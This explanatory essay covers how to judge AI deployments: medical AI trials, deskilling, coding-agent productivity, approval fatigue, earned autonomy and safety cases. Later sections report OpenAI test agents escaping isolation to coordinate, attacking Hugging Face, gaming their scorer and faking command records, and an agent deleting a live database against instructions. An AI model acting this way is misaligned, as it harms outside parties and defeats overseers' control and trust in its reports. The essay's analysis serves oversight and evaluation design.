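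The trial's researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised the rate of interval cancers by no more than 20%, because it would save so much work. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore passed the test, but the fall could be due to chance. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The trial would satisfy a deployment criterion that allowed a slight increase in interval cancers, and it showed a clear gain in detection and a clear reduction in workload.

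Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of the rest, but by then they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. The trial would have to follow the women for much longer to show whether fewer of them die.

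This comparison is the right one for a screening program that uses two radiologists, because that is what women would otherwise get. It's less informative for a country where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. Since the software never made the final decision alone, the trial can't show whether the radiologist and software together did better than the software would have alone, or how many women benefited when a radiologist overruled it.

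### When the baseline moves

A trial that randomizes patients treats the doctor's skill as fixed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for signs that this skill changes once doctors start using AI. They studied four Polish centers that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

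The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734).

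These figures support opposite conclusions, depending on the decision:

| Decision | Relevant comparison | Adenoma detection |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce AI? | doctors using AI, once they are used to it, against doctors who have never had it | 25.3% against 28.4% |
| Withdraw AI? | the same doctors now, with and without it | 25.3% against 22.4% |

A hospital that looked only at current examinations would conclude that AI adds 2.9 points. But if AI caused the whole fall in unaided detection, patients would have been better off had the hospital never introduced it. The baseline for deciding whether to introduce the system is the skill doctors would have had without it. Once their skill has fallen, though, withdrawing the system could leave patients worse off.

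The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed between the two periods it compares. The centers recorded 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Neither the 2.9-point difference nor the 3.1-point gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is statistically significant alone.

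Loss of skill would also weaken the override. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas is less likely to notice one that the machine has missed. The same problem can distort a trial like MASAI. When the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, any skill they lose by using AI also worsens the results of the group without AI, which makes the benefit of AI look larger than it is.

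To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to randomize doctors or whole clinics instead of patients. Some clinics would get the machine and others would continue without it for a year or more. The researchers would then compare how the clinics perform in their normal work, and also test the doctors in both groups without the machine.

### Choosing between observation, a trial and a staged release

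Someone who has to decide whether to deploy a system can choose the method in this order:

1. *Fix the comparison.* Before looking at any data, write down the baseline, the outcome, the margin and the acceptable error rate. Use what people would do without the system as the baseline, including the skill they would have kept.
2. *Work out how many cases it will take.* For a harm that may not happen at all during the test, divide 3 by the baseline's rate of harm. For a difference between two success rates, use the ordinary sample-size formula.
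3. *Run a randomized trial if that number is within reach.* Randomize patients or trips if the machine's effect ends with each one. Randomize doctors, drivers or sites if using the machine may change how people work.
4. *Rely on observation if the system is already in use elsewhere and its advantage is large.* Calculate how big an error in the comparison would have to be to erase the advantage, as with the 136 excluded crashes. An advantage of a few percent rarely survives this check.
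5. *Release in stages if the worst harms are too rare to measure beforehand.* Start with few users, in conditions where a mistake does little damage and someone can stop the system safely. Check common harms first and rarer ones as use grows. Because each stage is another chance to be wrong, divide the error rate among them. With five stages and an overall rate of 5%, each test has to use 1%, and showing that the injury rate is below the human one takes 6.0 million injury-free miles instead of 3.9 million.
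6. *Count the cost of waiting.* RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use would let automated cars learn faster and become safer sooner. This favors an early first stage if the evidence already points to a benefit. It is a weak reason to skip a stage, since the cars learn from early mistakes only if somebody is measuring them.
7. *Keep measuring after release.* Test people without the machine from time to time, repeat the comparison after major updates, and decide in advance which result would lead to withdrawal.

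## Applying the criterion to general-purpose AI agents

Software that reads mammograms answers one question about each image, and doctors often learn later whether the answer was right. A general-purpose AI agent has no fixed task. It combines a language model with software that lets the model run programs, edit files and open web pages. The model then uses the results to choose its next action.

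Suppose a company that sells payroll software wants to give a general-purpose AI agent to its ten developers. A developer describes a feature, and the agent writes the code, tests it and downloads whatever it needs from the internet. It asks for approval at a few steps and does the rest by itself, so it is an autonomous system. The company wants to know whether its developers will do better with the agent than without it.

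### What the developers would do without it

A driver who turns off her car's assistance still makes the same trip, but developers without an agent would do different work. They would drop some features, write others more simply, and probably keep using an older AI tool that completes code as they type.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer proposes to add to a project's shared code. The researchers had records for 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Other comparisons give AI less credit:

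| Comparison | Rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 72% |
| The same, without changes that affected everyone in the same month | 46% |
| Adopters against colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, averaged over all months of use | 14% to 18%, which could be chance |

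He and his colleagues use 46% as their main estimate. They think the lowest figures are too low, because those methods treat a steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as if it would have happened anyway. But 46% could be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and people who were about to become more productive may have used it most.

The criterion's margin can't be zero either, because agents are expensive to run. The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

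### More code is not more benefit

Crashes harm everyone involved, so crash counts are some evidence about benefit. Pull request counts are harder to interpret, because a pull request may contain a feature that thousands of people need or one that nobody will use. In one study, He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines. They acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the extra code is worth.

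Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone:

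| What they counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A company would report a gain of 180% if it counted commits, but 30% if it counted releases. Even a release isn't a benefit until someone uses it. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that businesses buy or build for themselves, so it provides little evidence about payroll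 systems.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI doesn't speed up as much, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. At 0, neither could make up for a shortage of the other, and higher values mean that they can replace each other more easily. A simplified model with one stage and equal weights shows what 0.25 implies:

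output = [½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>]<sup>−1/3</sup>

Here A is the amount of code, H is the human effort that turns code into a product, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With 2.8 times as much code it rises by 24%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. The payroll company could escape this limit by letting the agent review and release code as well, but fewer people would then be able to notice its mistakes.

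Suppose the company normally releases ten features a month, each earning $20,000. If the agent raises releases by 30%, the three extra features earn $60,000. At $856 per developer, the agent costs about $8,600, which leaves a gain of $51,400. But suppose quicker releases also raise the monthly chance of a serious failure, such as publishing everyone's salaries, by 5 percentage points, and such a failure does $1 million of damage. The expected gain falls to $1,400. If the chance rises by 6 points, the agent does more harm than good. The company can't estimate this increase from its count of pull requests.

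### Harm to people outside the company

The payroll company may not pay for most of that damage. If it pays $200,000 and the people whose salaries it published bear the rest, it still expects to gain about $39,400 a month when the chance of failure rises by 6 points. The system then passes a test that counts only the company's gains and losses, but fails one that counts everyone's.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. The evaluation organization METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700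 of the agents joined the attack.

The test asked agents to exploit known weaknesses in software, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents took part even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

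An assisted car endangers people near it, so an engineer can list the affected groups as drivers, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. An agent with internet access may reach almost any organization's computers, so nobody can list every group it might affect in advance. Hugging Face gained nothing from the test, so a criterion requiring a net benefit for each affected group would have ruled out the test if anyone had foreseen the attack. A developer therefore has to limit what the agent can reach.

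Testing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would find a way out of its isolation and tell the others. A test of 100 separate agents has a 99% chance of missing this. In a run of 20,000 agents, the developer should expect two such discoveries, and either could spread to hundreds of agents that would never have found a way out on their own. The July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. METR traced the main message board to a single agent, and more than 50 others had joined within a few hours.

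### Approving actions all day

A pilot who overrides an autopilot is controlling one aircraft and has trained for its common failures. A developer who supervises an agent may get a request for approval every few minutes, each about a different file, program or website. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this arrangement wears down the person it depends on. (Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face.)

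They argue that the user becomes less able to catch a serious mistake as the agent takes on more work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. The user has to judge these while doing her own work, and most of the agent's requests for approval turn out to be harmless, so she starts approving them without much thought, which researchers call approval fatigue. She also loses practice at the work the agent now does for her, as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

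Mitchell and colleagues point out another problem, one that mostly doesn't arise with cars and cockpits. Developers often use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever plans sound confident and are easy to skim, training may reward those qualities and make mistakes even harder for later users to see.

This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other kinds of automation, and it cites no study that followed the whole cycle from fatigue to retraining. Data on code review fit part of the argument. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% by the end. The share of changes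 that developers later had to undo did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

AI-written code does not always get less review than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People reviewed AI-written ones less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Review was much rarer for people who operate fleets of agents. Their review rate was only about 50% before these tools came into use, and it then fell below 30%.

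Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including regular work without AI, shifts and breaks, and asking reviewers for their own view before they see the agent's. Supervisors can also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many a reviewer catches. If she catches 30 out of 50, her detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 74%. A company needs this rate to work out whether an override protects anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

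### When the agent shouldn't have to ask

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that agents should have more freedom when people can undo their actions and an independent check exists. He also considers how much damage a mistake would do, whether a person has time to review the action, and whether an attacker could influence it. He applies this to single actions, not to whole agents:

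| Action | Most freedom he would allow |
|---|---|
| Feeding random inputs to software in an isolated test environment | The agent acts alone |
| Blocking a suspicious source of traffic for a limited time | The agent acts within limits that people set beforehand, and they can stop it |
| Changing the code that controls logins or encryption | A person approves each change |
| Changing the requirements or the agent's own limits | People decide |

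Asking a person to approve fewer actions could improve supervision. Suppose, for example, that an agent asks a developer to approve 200 actions a day. Reading each request properly takes two minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total, so she skims them and catches 20% of the dangerous ones. If the agent asks only about the 20 actions that would be hardest to undo, she can read them all in 40 minutes and catch 90% of the dangerous ones among them. If those 20 include 80% of all dangerous actions, she catches 72% overall. She catches more than before as long as the 20 include more than about 22% of all dangerous actions. Ghanem hypothesizes that a narrower queue will work better when there are many actions, but reports no experiment.

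Mistakes in software can be easier to reverse than mistakes in driving, since a developer can often restore an earlier version. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and the data was recovered from a stored copy. But a salary list cannot be made secret again once it is public. A company therefore has to judge whether an action is reversible for everyone it affects, not only for the company's own files.

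The check must also be independent of the agent. Suppose half of all coding tasks are easy and half are hard, and an AI system introduces a flaw in 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. A second AI system that checks the code misses 10% of flaws in easy tasks and 50% in hard ones. The average flaw rate is 10% and the average miss rate is 30%, so if the two were independent, 3% of tasks would have an undetected flaw. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.5 = 4.6%. The extra 1.6 points arise because flaws and misses tend to occur on the same tasks, as when a person and a machine share weaknesses. Ghanem expects this excess to be larger when both systems come from the same model family or learned from the same data, and he recommends measuring it whenever either system changes. Using different models helps. In an experiment he cites by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, majority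 voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study he cites, voting among five versions achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have given. Conventional tools that test for a specific kind of flaw don't share a language model's weaknesses, but they can't determine whether the company asked for the right software.

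Mitchell and colleagues also favor clear limits on what an agent may do alone, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell had taken a stronger position in 2025, when she and other colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. They reasoned that the risks to people grow as people give up control. A net-benefit test would support a ban only if the risks always exceeded the benefits, which this argument doesn't prove. The case for a ban is stronger when outsiders bear the harm and nobody can estimate its size. The case for a ban doesn't apply to Ghanem's isolated test environment, where people have set the limits.

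### Autonomy that grows with a good record

A company could also start with tight restrictions and relax them as the agent proves reliable. Agent developers and regulators increasingly favor this approach. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, worked out a version of it for robots. Their robot has four levels of autonomy:

- a person does the task;
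- the robot asks for approval before each action;
- the robot acts while a person watches and can override it;
- the robot acts without supervision.

The robot learns how people react at each level and chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, including people's time. Suppose that approving an action takes a person one minute, watching it takes half a minute, and overriding it takes five more. Acting under supervision takes less of people's time than asking if 0.5 + 5*p* < 1, where *p* is the probability of an override. The robot should therefore stop asking once people override fewer than one action in ten. It must get people's permission before it tries a level they haven't yet allowed.

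Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on the most efficient level of autonomy for every action. They assume that each situation keeps recurring, that people respond consistently, and that people would permit every level on the way to the best one. In a simulation, a delivery robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions on its first trip. By trip 150, after about 275 human responses, it had stopped asking. It did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. The people were also simulated, and the simulation did not include fatigue.

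In this model, competence belongs to the human and robot together, so a robot that people underestimate stays more restricted than it needs to be. Approval fatigue could cause the opposite mistake and give an AI agent too much freedom. Suppose 15% of an agent's actions are wrong. An attentive developer would override all of them, which is more than the 10% limit, so the agent should keep asking for approval. A tired developer who notices only a fifth of them would override 3% of the agent's actions, and the same rule would give the agent more freedom. A company that uses approvals to decide when to give an agent more autonomy therefore needs another measure of mistakes, such as planted errors or a later audit of randomly chosen actions.

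A good record is also evidence only about the kinds of action it contains. If an agent makes 3,000 changes without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate for similar changes is below about one in 1,000. But if most were corrections to website text, the record provides almost no evidence about changes to salary payments. Updating the underlying model weakens the evidence further, because Basich and colleagues assume that the system's abilities stay fixed.

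The agent must also not be able to alter the record. In the July incident, some agents found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### The evidence for releasing an agent

A public authority investigated the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen and published its findings. METR's team, by contrast, worked at OpenAI's invitation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and agreed that the company could remove non-public information from the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators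 in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned changes would remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Without one, a developer can fix the weakness that agents exploited but can't tell whether the agents would look for another.

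If a developer shelves a new agent because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, the developer is applying a criterion other than net benefit. An agent that exceeds its permissions once in 1,000 tasks might still leave people better off on average, and one that never exceeds them might produce software that nobody wants. But testers can observe a breach directly, whereas the average harm depends on everything an agent might do after a breach. Unless the developer can put an upper limit on that harm, it can't show that the benefits exceed it.

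A safety case is one way to establish such a limit. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step. For the payroll agent, the company might argue that the agent can't reach the live salary records, that a separate program blocks its connections to unapproved websites, and that someone can shut the agent down before a fault spreads. A reviewer could challenge each claim, for example by trying to reach the records from the agent's account.

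The company can combine this argument with a trial. Suppose the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent brings in at least $30,000 a month after its running costs. If the safety case supports a limit of 2% on the monthly chance of a $1 million failure, the expected harm is at most $20,000 a month and the agent passes. With a limit of 4%, the expected harm could be up to $40,000, so the agent fails. If the safety case also has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the two figures is wrong could be up to 10%.

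This calculation isn't possible for a training run or an early test, because the agent has no users yet and nobody has measured a gain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A developer therefore needs a safety case before the test begins, and has to judge it against an absolute limit on harm to outsiders. Such a limit is closer to Murphy and Woods's standard than to Russell's.
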